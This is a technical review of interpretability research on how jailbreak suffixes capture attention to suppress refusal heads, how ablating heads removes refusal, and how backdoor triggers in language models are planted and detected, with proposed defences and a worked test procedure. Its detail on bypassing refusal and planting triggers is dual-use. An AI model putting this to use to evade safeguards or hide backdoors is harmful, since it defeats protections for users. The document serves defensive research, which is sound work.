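If a model stops refusing after a change to some heads, it may have lost general competence, its ability to recognize harm, or its ability to act on that recognition. Attack success alone does not show which of these it lost.

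The model's competence after ablation is the easiest thing to check. Zhou and colleagues found little loss on five language and reasoning tests after ablating safety heads in Llama 2. Yin and colleagues give examples of coherent replies but leave a full set of ability tests to later work. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen said it wasn't sure what the user meant in 4% of its replies with 100 heads masked and in 46% with 200.

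*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An intervention must turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without comparably damaging ordinary behaviour. No head in Qwen2.5-1.5B met this standard. Ablating each of the 336 heads alone left the refusal rate unchanged, and ablating many together produced garbage on both harmful and harmless prompts. These results are evidence against a small group of refusal heads in this model, although backup heads could hide the effect of ablating one.

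The amount of damage can also depend on how widely researchers intervene. When Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from every earlier component of Phi-4-Mini, its score fell by 22.4 points on a general knowledge test and 28.1 points on mathematics problems. When they changed only the selected components, and only about half of the direction's dimensions, both losses stayed below 2 points.

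Recognition is harder to judge, because neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested whether the altered models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One of Yin and colleagues' examples suggests that a model can lose part of a request's meaning. The request was for a way to evade a screening tool, but after a shift in four heads, Llama 3 explained how to use the tool. In another example, it complied with the harmful request.

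Weng and colleagues' measurements show that a recognition signal can be present without a strong refusal signal. Under one jailbreak method, ReNeLLM, both signals were weak. Under two others, PAIR and AutoDAN, more of the recognition signal remained, but the MLPs still wrote little refusal signal. In six reasoning models, harmfulness stayed detectable during reasoning, but the MLPs wrote a strong refusal signal only at the start of the answer. The early heads are therefore better described as supplying evidence for refusal than as the location of safety. A jailbreak could weaken that evidence, or leave much of it in place and stop later layers from acting on it.

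## Do jailbreak prompts work by capturing attention?

Some jailbreak prompts work at least partly by capturing attention. An adversarial suffix is a string of mostly meaningless tokens that an automated search adds to a harmful request. The suffix draws attention away from the request in heads that support refusal, and attacks usually fail when a few important positions can't attend to the suffix. Other jailbreaks also reduce attention to the request, but the evidence that this is why they work is weaker.

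### Heads that turn from the request to the suffix

An early paper, *Feint and Attack* (2024), found that models attend mostly to the sensitive words in plain harmful requests, but reported only a possible correlation between attention and jailbreak success. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied specific heads in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using one adversarial suffix. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

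With the request alone, the vector at the prompt's last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction. The random suffix barely changed this, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight heads that normally write most strongly along that direction. With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote much less along it, and their attention at the last token shifted from the request to the suffix.

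The suffix can't have changed the vectors at the request's tokens, because those tokens come first and a decoder can't attend to later ones. So the heads' output must have fallen because they attended less to the request, because the later tokens supplied something different, or both. Arditi and colleagues did not test whether restoring the original attention would bring back refusal, and they note that they analyzed only one model and one suffix.

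### Where the suffix acts

In a much larger study, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B on 741 harmful requests. A search method called GCG had produced each suffix for a single request. They defined a suffix's universality as the share of the 741 requests on which it worked. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

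To find where jailbreak suffixes act, researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and prevented one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix in any layer. The template tokens, which separate the user's message from the reply, mattered most. When they couldn't attend to the suffix, nearly every attack failed. Preventing the reply tokens from attending to it stopped attacks only occasionally.

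The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last template token, so the block might have worked only by keeping the model from opening with agreement. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by supplying such an opening themselves. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts, each pair containing a failed and a successful prompt for the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made the jailbreak succeed in most cases. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply helped slightly.

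These results are strong evidence that the attack depends on what the template tokens receive, but they don't show whether the suffix works by adding information or by drawing attention away from the request. Blocking attention to the suffix removes its information, but it also increases attention to the other tokens, including the harmful request, because the softmax redistributes the weight. The patch can't separate the two explanations either, because it copies everything the template tokens received, not just the part from the suffix.

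### How to calculate dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure a suffix's influence with a score called dominance. It is a contribution to the output of a layer's attention block, not a raw attention weight. Leaving aside normalisation, let Y with subscript i→j be the vector that position j receives from token i through head h, which is the attention weight times the transformed value. The dominance of a group of tokens T is

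$$D_T=\frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in T}\sum_h Y_{i\to j}^{(h)},\;Y_j\right\rangle}{\lVert Y_j\rVert^2}$$

Here j is the last template token, and Y_j is the layer's total attention output at that position. The scores of all tokens add up to 1. Unlike the value-weighted contribution, dominance counts only the part of each vector that lies along the total. The example below uses invented numbers for a layer with one head, two dimensions and a total output of (1, 0).

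| Source | Attention weight | Weighted vector | Length | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Request | 0.10 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Suffix | 0.20 | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

An attention map would highlight the first token, which is an attention sink, but the suffix supplies most of the layer's output. High dominance is much better evidence of influence than high attention, but it doesn't show an effect on refusal. The layer's output could be small compared with the rest of the residual stream or point in a direction unrelated to refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the role of particular directions and of the MLPs to future work.

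In one example, the request's dominance began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix became dominant after layer 15. The researchers then averaged dominance over the upper half of the layers and compared GCG suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, forceful harmless instructions and handwritten jailbreak instructions. The GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other group. Dominance this strong may therefore be specific to suffixes found by a search.

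### Universal suffixes have higher dominance

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, across 350 suffixes, and 0.62 in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, across 100 suffixes. The two were unrelated in Gemma2's first and last layers.

The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of the model's compliance. This also shows that a suffix can have high dominance and still fail.

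Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers collected the suffixes. They added many from intermediate steps of the searches, and dominance rises as a search proceeds. If universality rises too, the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Capturing attention isn't always enough for a jailbreak. In an experiment in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, attacks reduced Gemma-2-9B's attention to the system prompt by an average of 45.8% in the targeted layers, but only 1% of them succeeded.

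### Reducing the suffix's contribution

If dominance helps a suffix work, reducing it should weaken the attack. A defender doesn't know which tokens form the suffix, so Ben-Tov and colleagues considered all the vectors that the template tokens receive from the user's text. They took the 1% with the highest attention weights, across all layers and heads, and scaled them to a tenth of their size. They chose the test prompts so that about 60% of the attacks would succeed without the defence.

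| Model | Attack success before | After | AlpacaEval before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.02% | 9.32% | 65.59% | 63.36% | 56.72% | 55.72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.02% | 16.31% | 35.18% | 34.21% | 57.54% | 56.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.03% | 23.69% | 54.30% | 52.74% | 67.33% | 66.70% |

The defence lowered scores by at most 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model, and by at most 1.0 point on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

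This experiment helps answer the question the blocking test left open. The defence shrinks the vectors after the softmax, so the request doesn't directly gain the attention the suffix loses. The attacks' failure suggests that the suffix's own contribution matters, not only the attention it takes from the request. However, the selected 1% may include vectors from the request, and Ben-Tov and colleagues report no comparison with shrinking a random 1%.

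### Attention to the request in other jailbreaks

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tested whether other jailbreaks also reduce attention to the harmful request. For each head, they added up the attention that the prompt's last token gives to the request, then divided the total with the jailbreak text by the total without it:

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{p_{\text{with jailbreak text}}}{p_{\text{request alone}}}$$

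The median of this ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during a GCG search against Gemma2-9B. It also fell in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models tested.

Any added text will tend to lower the ratio, because the request then competes with more tokens. A second experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Hu and colleagues designed it for another purpose, to imitate a prompt's path from failure to success. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the jailbreak text with a neutral placeholder, which left the prompt about as long as before. As they left more of the text intact, attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell. The pattern held for three types of jailbreak:

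- GCG adds a suffix.
- AutoDAN rewrites the text around the request, for example by framing it as a character's speech.
- Many-shot jailbreaking puts a series of example dialogues before the request.

The common pattern is informative, but the ratio uses raw attention weights. It also treats a fall from 0.5 to 0.15 the same as a fall from 0.005 to 0.0015, although the second may hardly affect the head's output. Many heads that attend mostly to a sink could have falls this small.

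Hu and colleagues also proposed a defence that sharpens attention within the user's prompt by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. On a set of jailbreaks that all worked without a defence, it reduced the average attack success rate to 51%. The models' average AlpacaEval score fell from 83.15% to 80.72%.

This doesn't show that attention returned to the request. Hu and colleagues point out that sharpening could instead concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, and the model might then no longer recognize what the user is asking for.

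The two defences also change attention in nearly opposite ways. Ben-Tov and colleagues weaken the contributions with the highest attention weights, while sharpening raises the highest weights further. Prompts that a search has fitted closely to one model may be so fragile that many different changes to attention would break them. But fragility can't fully explain why sharpening works, because sharpening also helped when GCG searched for new suffixes against the defended models. Average attack success fell from 42% without the defence to 23% at the strongest setting.

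A jailbreak can also dilute attention without a suffix. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that some heads attend relatively less to the harmful request as the model's reasoning text grows. The researchers picked the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 where this effect was strongest. Ablating six of them weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than ablating six random heads. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 had more effect than deeper ones. The comparison with random heads is better causal evidence than a falling attention ratio, but it measured the refusal signal, not the model's replies.

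### Losing the request or gaining a counter-signal

A jailbreak could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request or by adding a signal against refusal. Yin and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They multiplied each token's attention weight by how strongly its value vector supports refusal, compared with the average for harmless prompts. In the heads that jailbreaks suppress, the jailbreak text contributed a median of about −1.5 standard deviations.

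If the suppressed heads had only moved their attention to ordinary text, their scores should have fallen to about zero, the level of harmless prompts. A score well below zero suggests that the jailbreak text makes these heads counteract refusal.

The words of the request contributed almost nothing, as we would expect if the heads had also largely stopped attending to the request. Comparing this with the same words' contribution in a refused prompt would help test this explanation. The analysis pools several types of jailbreak, so the balance between the two effects may vary by type.

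### Jailbreaks that reword the request

Some role-play prompts rewrite the request and spread its meaning over a whole scene. An analyst then has no intact request to track attention to, and there is no separate string that could capture that attention. Hu and colleagues tested their defence on such prompts, produced by a method called PAIR, but did not measure attention on them.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this difficulty by measuring internal features instead of attention. When a reworded harmful request succeeded, the features associated with refusal were much less active than they were for the plain version. Features associated with harm also seemed to change in a Gemma model, but less in a Llama model. Rewording can therefore weaken the refusal signal, but these measurements don't show whether attention is involved.

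### A conflict between continuing and refusing

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a jailbreak that depends on the position of a phrase inviting the model to continue a text. The model usually refuses when the phrase is in one position but complies much more often when the same phrase is moved to another. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to continue a text competes with its training to refuse.

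They used path patching to find the heads involved and scored each one by

$$\Delta=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}}\,\|\,P_{\text{jailbreak}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

where each P is the model's probability distribution over the next token. The formula implies that they copied a head's output from the refused run into the jailbreak run, although one passage in the paper describes the reverse. Suppose the first term is 5. An irrelevant head copied into the jailbreak run would leave the second term at 5, for a score of zero. Copied into the refused run, the same head would leave the second term at zero and get a score of 5, so irrelevant heads would score near the top. Deng and colleagues report that most heads had little effect, which fits only the first direction.

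In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the heads with the largest effects were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The researchers set each of the top ten to zero and called it a safety head if attack success rose, or a continuation head if attack success fell. The table shows attack success on three sets of harmful requests after changes to three heads at once.

| Change | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
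|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads set to zero | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Safety heads multiplied by 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads set to zero | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Continuation heads multiplied by 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Random heads set to zero | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

The ablation results are partly circular because Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by how zeroing them affected the same requests. Multiplying the heads' outputs is a more independent check, and it gave the expected results. However, removing the three continuation heads left attack success at 70% to 77% of its original level, so the jailbreak doesn't depend on them alone.

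The safety heads seem to do different jobs in the two models tested. Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge whether a request was harmful, so "yes" meant recognising harm, not agreeing to help. In Llama 2, setting the safety heads to zero reduced the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%, and multiplying them by 5 raised it to 96.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, setting them to zero left recognition at 97.1%, but multiplying them by 5 lowered it to 44.6%.

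They conclude that Llama 2's safety heads help recognise harm, while Qwen2.5's mainly carry out refusal. The Llama 2 result supports the first claim fairly directly. The Qwen2.5 result shows that recognition doesn't need these heads, but the drop after multiplication could also come from general disruption.

Deng and colleagues then built a defence that runs the model normally, with stronger safety heads, and with stronger continuation heads. It combines the three sets of logits:

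$$z=z_{\text{normal}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}}-z_{\text{continuation}})$$

The defence reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11% in Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen2.5. Applying it to random heads instead reduced attack success only to 24% and 30%. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter, but the researchers tuned α on the same test requests, so the benefit is probably somewhat overstated. The defence also reduced Qwen2.5's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5% to 61.6%. A copy of the model trained to imitate the defended one scored 71.9%, and attacks on it succeeded 8% of the time.

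These tests suggest that the outputs of different heads compete, but they don't measure where the heads attend. The competition could happen without any token capturing attention. Deng and colleagues leave open whether it also explains suffix and role-play attacks.

### How a suffix differs from a backdoor trigger

A suffix that captures attention can look much like a backdoor trigger on an attention map, but it is made differently. A backdoor attacker changes the model's weights so that it responds to a trigger, while a suffix search leaves the weights fixed and changes the text until the model responds. The captured attention therefore reveals a weakness in ordinary heads rather than a planted circuit. GCG selects suffixes only for making an agreeable reply more likely, not for attracting attention.

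An analyst studying a backdoor can give the trigger to a clean model and check whether its heads also attend to it. For a jailbreak suffix, there is no separate clean model to compare, so a better control is a random suffix of the same length, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiment.

A backdoor usually has one intended trigger, but Ben-Tov and colleagues collected hundreds of jailbreak suffixes for a single model, so filtering out one known string would leave many others. Pruning the captured heads might weaken refusal even when there is no suffix, because the eight heads in Arditi and colleagues' experiment are the ones that write most strongly along the refusal direction.

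## When does concentrated attention mark a trigger?

An attention head's concentration on a token is good evidence of a trigger when the head doesn't concentrate on that token in ordinary text, the token's value vector is long, and replacing the token changes the model's output. Concentration alone is weak evidence, because an attention sink looks the same on an attention map. Finding no concentration is also weak evidence that a model is clean, because some backdoors work with little attention to any single word, and others have no trigger word.

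### Four combinations of attention and effect

A token can receive heavy or light attention, and it can matter or not matter to the output. All four combinations occur.

| Attention to the token | Effect on the output | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Large | A rare-word trigger in a BERT classifier | The trigger received 0.890 of the attention in the most concentrated 1% of heads, and inserting it changes the label |
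| Heavy | Little or none | An attention sink, such as SEP in BERT | SEP received over half the attention in layers 6 to 10, but changing that attention barely affected the loss |
| Light | Large | The Latin trigger for French in Gaperon | The highest average weights were 0.10 to 0.12, but the trigger worked 98.9% of the time |
| Light | Little or none | The same Latin tokens, shuffled | Attention was diffuse, every head tested had an effect near zero, and only 12% of prompts favoured French |

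The rare-word and Latin triggers differ less than the table suggests. Averaged over all heads, the BERT trigger received an attention weight of 0.125. Lyu combined a trigger's tokens into one before measuring, while Kulumba and colleagues measured each of the nine Latin tokens separately, so the whole Latin phrase received more than 0.12. The clearer difference is that a few BERT heads attend almost entirely to the trigger, while no single early head dominates in Gaperon.

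A token's importance can also change with depth. Gaperon's early layers need all three Latin words. Kulumba and colleagues found that from layer 28 onwards, corrupting any of the first eight trigger positions had little effect, while corrupting the ninth stopped the switch to French, because the ninth position held the whole signal by then. An analyst who tested only the late layers would wrongly conclude that eight of the nine tokens did nothing.

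The table classifies tokens, not heads. A rare word can clearly cause the wrong label even if the heads that attend to it most don't carry its influence. In BERT, pruning those heads left most of the backdoor intact.

### From the beginning token to the trigger

The same model can show both kinds of heavy attention. CLIP, a vision-language model, matches images with captions using a separate encoder for each. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors that make CLIP's text encoder give every triggered caption nearly the same vector, such as the one for "cat".

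One experiment compared a benign and a backdoored model on the caption "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" was the trigger. Averaged over all layers and heads, attention rested mainly on the beginning token in the benign model and on "zzzz" in the backdoored one. The beginning token also dominated across 375 benign captions, and the trigger dominated across 375 triggered ones.

During backdoor training, attention gradually moved from the beginning token to the trigger as the backdoor loss fell. The vectors at different positions in a triggered caption became more alike at almost the same rate, and their average cosine similarity ended at around 0.8. Wang and colleagues rescaled each of these measurements to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows when the changes happened but not how large they were. It also doesn't show that the attention shift caused the backdoor, since both could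 result from other changes in the weights.

Attention is concentrated in both cases, so why do the vectors become alike only when it falls on the trigger? Value vectors offer an explanation. Suppose that two positions each give 0.9 of their attention to a shared token and 0.1 to a different word. The two words have perpendicular value vectors of length 1, and the shared token has a perpendicular one of length v. The cosine similarity of the head's outputs at the two positions is

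$$\frac{(0.9v)^2}{(0.9v)^2+0.1^2}$$

The similarity is 0.17 for a sink with v = 0.05 and 0.99 for a trigger with v = 1. The attention weights are identical in both cases, but only the trigger makes the outputs alike. Wang and colleagues' proof similarly assumes that the token that attracts the attention has a much shorter value vector than the other tokens in benign captions, and one of comparable length in triggered captions.

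Their detector, AMDET, looks for this similarity instead of measuring attention. It searches for an artificial embedding that makes the token vectors alike and changes the caption's meaning. On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, it had an average precision of 91.87% and a recall of 88.89%. The search also succeeded on OpenAI's original CLIP, which nobody had deliberately backdoored, so token similarity needs a clean baseline as much as attention does. To reject such models, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the embedding it found. In one test on CLIP, loosening this check reduced precision from 75.65% to 63.43%.

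### A trigger next to a sink

An analyst who ignores the start of a prompt because attention sinks form there could miss a real trigger. Shang and colleagues studied backdoors in unlearned models, which developers have trained further to remove particular knowledge. The trigger makes the model recover that knowledge. The table shows how well one model reproduced removed passages from books. Before unlearning, it scored 99.70 on the same scale.

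| Position of the trigger | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 90.71 |
| Middle | 1.47 |
| End | 0.45 |

Position mattered far less in ordinary backdoors. In Llama-2-7B-Chat without unlearning, triggers at all three positions succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on three tasks. On the fourth, a jailbreaking task, they succeeded 31% to 36% of the time, and triggers at the start had no advantage.

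A trigger can work in a position that usually acts as an attention sink, because the position doesn't determine what the token there contributes. Every later position in a decoder can attend to a token near the start. If training lengthens that token's value vector, the attention it receives will carry more of its signal. Shang and colleagues found that in the unlearned model, attention to the trigger rose markedly and, on triggered text, the value vectors in the first eight positions were longer than in the original model.

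Shang and colleagues also set attention to the first eight positions to zero in every head and layer. Recovery fell from 90.71 to 0.14, while the score for knowledge the model should keep fell only from 60.47 to 58.02. They conclude that attention sinks are a key mechanism of the backdoor. But the trigger was also in those positions, so the change stopped the rest of the prompt from attending to it. Blocking attention to only the beginning token would be a better test of the sink's role.

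Another result suggests that being near a sink isn't enough. When the researchers put three unrelated tokens before the trigger, recovery fell to 1.41, although the trigger still began within the first eight positions. The model may have learned to respond to the trigger only in its exact training position.

### Backdoors without a trigger word

In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input. One of the models tested, Gemma-3-4B, sorts news articles by topic but labels any input of at least 90 tokens "World", even if the text is ordinary.

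Integrated gradients gave the highest attribution to the tokens around and after the boundary, not to any particular word. This suggested that position mattered, but the model could have been responding to the number of tokens, their absolute positions, the distances between them, or an artefact of the chat format. The researchers separated some of these explanations by changing how the model received a text without changing its words.

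| Input | Share labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| Texts of 30 to 60 tokens | 24.2% |
| Same texts, all position numbers raised by 40 or 80 | 24.2% |
| Same texts, position numbers doubled | 81.7% |
| Same texts, position numbers tripled | 100% |
| Texts of 50 tokens | 26.7% |
| Same texts with 50 padding tokens that the model ignores | 26.7% |
| Ordinary texts of 100 tokens | 100% |

Raising every position number by the same amount, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, had no effect. This is evidence against absolute position as the trigger. Padding also had no effect. It makes the stored input longer without adding tokens that the model can attend to, so this result rules out stored length. Doubling the position numbers, which stretches the distances, activated the backdoor on most short texts. The rate may have fallen short of 100% because a text of fewer than 46 tokens still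 spans fewer than 90 positions after doubling.

These tests showed that the model responds to the relative positions of the tokens it attends to, which attribution could not establish. The researchers don't report how stretched positions affect a clean model, so such unusual input might push texts towards "World" even without a backdoor. They also didn't test individual heads, so the result identifies the property that acts as the trigger but not the part of the network that detects it.

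Triggers based on sentence structure or style are less extreme cases, because the text does change. Chapagain and colleagues describe one attack that rewrites a sentence to open with a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when", followed by a comma. Another rewrites the text in the style of the Bible or poetry. A head might help detect the first pattern by attending to "when" or the comma. But both are common in ordinary text, and some BERT heads focus on commas anyway, so an analyst could easily mistake this attention for normal behaviour.

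Jin and colleagues argue that attention becomes more dispersed when the trigger is a sentence pattern. They use this to explain why 35.26% of sentence-structure attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier still succeeded after the pruning defence PURE, compared with 16.98% of rare-word attacks. This evidence is indirect, and bad paraphrases could explain much of the gap, because even a clean BERT assigned about a quarter of the rewritten reviews to the attacker's class in an earlier test. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that explicit trigger words attract disproportionate attention, while triggers based on meaning may spread their signal across the prompt.

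### An order of tests

When an attention map shows a suspicious token, an analyst can first run tests that only measure the model, then tests that change the text or the model. The table lists the expected results if the token is a trigger and the head helps carry its effect.

| Test | Expected result | What this result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the head with its behaviour on clean text | The head attends to the token much more than it does to other tokens there | A permanent sink or a fixed habit of the head |
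| 2. Multiply the attention weight by the length of the value vector | The contribution is still large | A token that attracts attention but supplies almost nothing |
| 3. Calculate the gradient | The output is sensitive to the token | Attention to a token with no local effect on the output |
| 4. Swap the token for a matched neutral one in the same position | The output returns to normal | Text length, position or the mere presence of an odd word as a sufficient cause |
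| 5. Move the token | The effect persists | An effect that depends on one position |
| 6. Ablate or patch the head | The effect weakens | A head that attends to the trigger but has no influence on the behaviour |

A negative result in the first three tests makes a token less likely to be a trigger but doesn't rule it out. The Latin trigger in Gaperon receives little attention from most heads, and a gradient can be close to zero when the trigger has saturated the output.

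The fourth test is the first to show that the token affects the output. Deleting the token instead can be misleading. The backdoor tested in *MetaBackdoor* had no trigger word, but a filter that deleted unusual words still reduced its success from 100% to 90.5%, only because the deletions shortened the average input from 100 tokens to 89.9.

Neutral words also make a better comparison than random noise. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the Latin trigger with common English words, Gaperon was more strongly and consistently biased toward English than it was with noise. For a rare trigger, the replacement should be rare too, or the test can't separate the trigger's effect from that of any rare word. The analyst should try several replacements and insert the suspected trigger into other texts. A trigger should have a similar effect in many texts, unlike an ordinary word such as "dull".

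If swapping the token changes nothing, the model's output on that text doesn't depend on it, although a second copy of the trigger could hide its effect. If moving the token destroys the effect, its position may be part of the trigger, as it was in the unlearned models. A negative result in the sixth test is evidence against the head only, and even then other heads may have compensated for its loss.

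When no token looks suspicious, the analyst can adapt the fourth test to a property of the whole text, such as its length, sentence structure or style. The analyst can change that property while keeping the meaning as close as possible, then check whether the output changes abruptly.

### One example through all six tests

Suppose a language model labels maintenance requests as "urgent" or "routine", and it labels "The boiler quill is leaking gas" as routine. At the last position, one head gives most of its attention to the beginning token and "quill".

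| Token | Attention weight | Usual weight | Length of value vector | Value-weighted contribution | Relative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning token | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| quill | 0.35 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| gas | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 1.6 |

In the first test, the head attends to the beginning token even more in ordinary requests, so that token's high weight is not unusual. The usual weight for "quill" is the average for other rare words in the same position, and "quill" receives almost six times that. In the second test, "quill" contributes far more than the beginning token, despite its lower attention weight.

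The third test also picks out "gas", which has an above-average gradient, but this could be because a gas leak is a good reason to label a request urgent. The head's attention to "gas" is not unusual, so "quill" is more likely to be the trigger.

The fourth test uses D, the log-probability of "routine" minus that of "urgent". The original request has a D of 3.0. Replacing "quill" with "ledge", another rare one-token word, lowers D to −3.8 and changes the label to "urgent". The analyst then replaces one neutral word in each of 50 other urgent requests. Inserting "quill" changes 47 of the labels to "routine", while inserting "ledge" changes only one. This is strong evidence that "quill" is a trigger and not just an important word in the first request.

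In the fifth test, the analyst puts "quill" at the start, middle and end of the 50 requests, keeping their length the same. The word changes 47, 46 and 48 labels respectively, so its effect doesn't depend on one position.

The sixth test checks whether this head carries the trigger's effect. The analyst runs the "quill" request but replaces the head's output with its output from the "ledge" request. D falls from 3.0 to 2.6, only 6% of the 6.8-point difference between the two requests. In the reverse patch, the head's output from the "quill" request raises D in the "ledge" request from −3.8 to −1.8, or 29% of the difference. The head can therefore pass on part of the trigger's effect, but the model hardly depends on the head.

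The analyst next uses half of the other requests to find five more heads that respond to "quill", then tests all six on the remaining half. Replacing their outputs with their "ledge" outputs removes 87% of the effect on average, while doing the same to six random heads from the same layers removes 3%. Together, the six heads account for most of the trigger's effect, although the first looked unimportant when tested alone.

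### When concentration is enough

Six tests are a lot of work, whereas one forward pass provides the attention weights for every head without any change to the model. When the trigger is a rare word in a BERT classifier's input, it often ranks near the top by these weights. Lyu observed strong concentration in backdoored models only when the trigger was present, so concentration is useful for checking incoming text. Das and colleagues found that adding attention to gradients worked better than using gradients alone.

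Some defences can be used without knowing whether attention causes the behaviour. Believe Your Eyes, the method for cleaning multimodal training data, uses attention only to choose which examples to discard. Discarding a few clean examples by mistake usually does little harm.

Concentrated attention is enough for choosing which tokens to test first, sending inputs to a reviewer or filtering a large dataset, if the analyst has a clean baseline and can tolerate some false alarms. It works best when the likely trigger is short and local. Das and colleagues assume that triggers are short, rare words because people notice longer ones more easily, but a trigger based on input length adds no suspicious text.

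Attention can also be one of several useful signals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which uses attention this way, as a significant defensive result. The paper also cites linear probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a reported AUC above 0.99. Some of those probes needed no examples of the trigger. If the aim is only to block a harmful response, a probe may be more useful than an attention map that points to a word.

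A lack of concentrated attention doesn't show that a model is clean, because the backdoor may have a diffuse trigger or the test inputs may not contain the trigger. Concentrated attention is also a poor basis for pruning, as the experiments on BERT showed, so a defender should run the sixth test before removing any heads.
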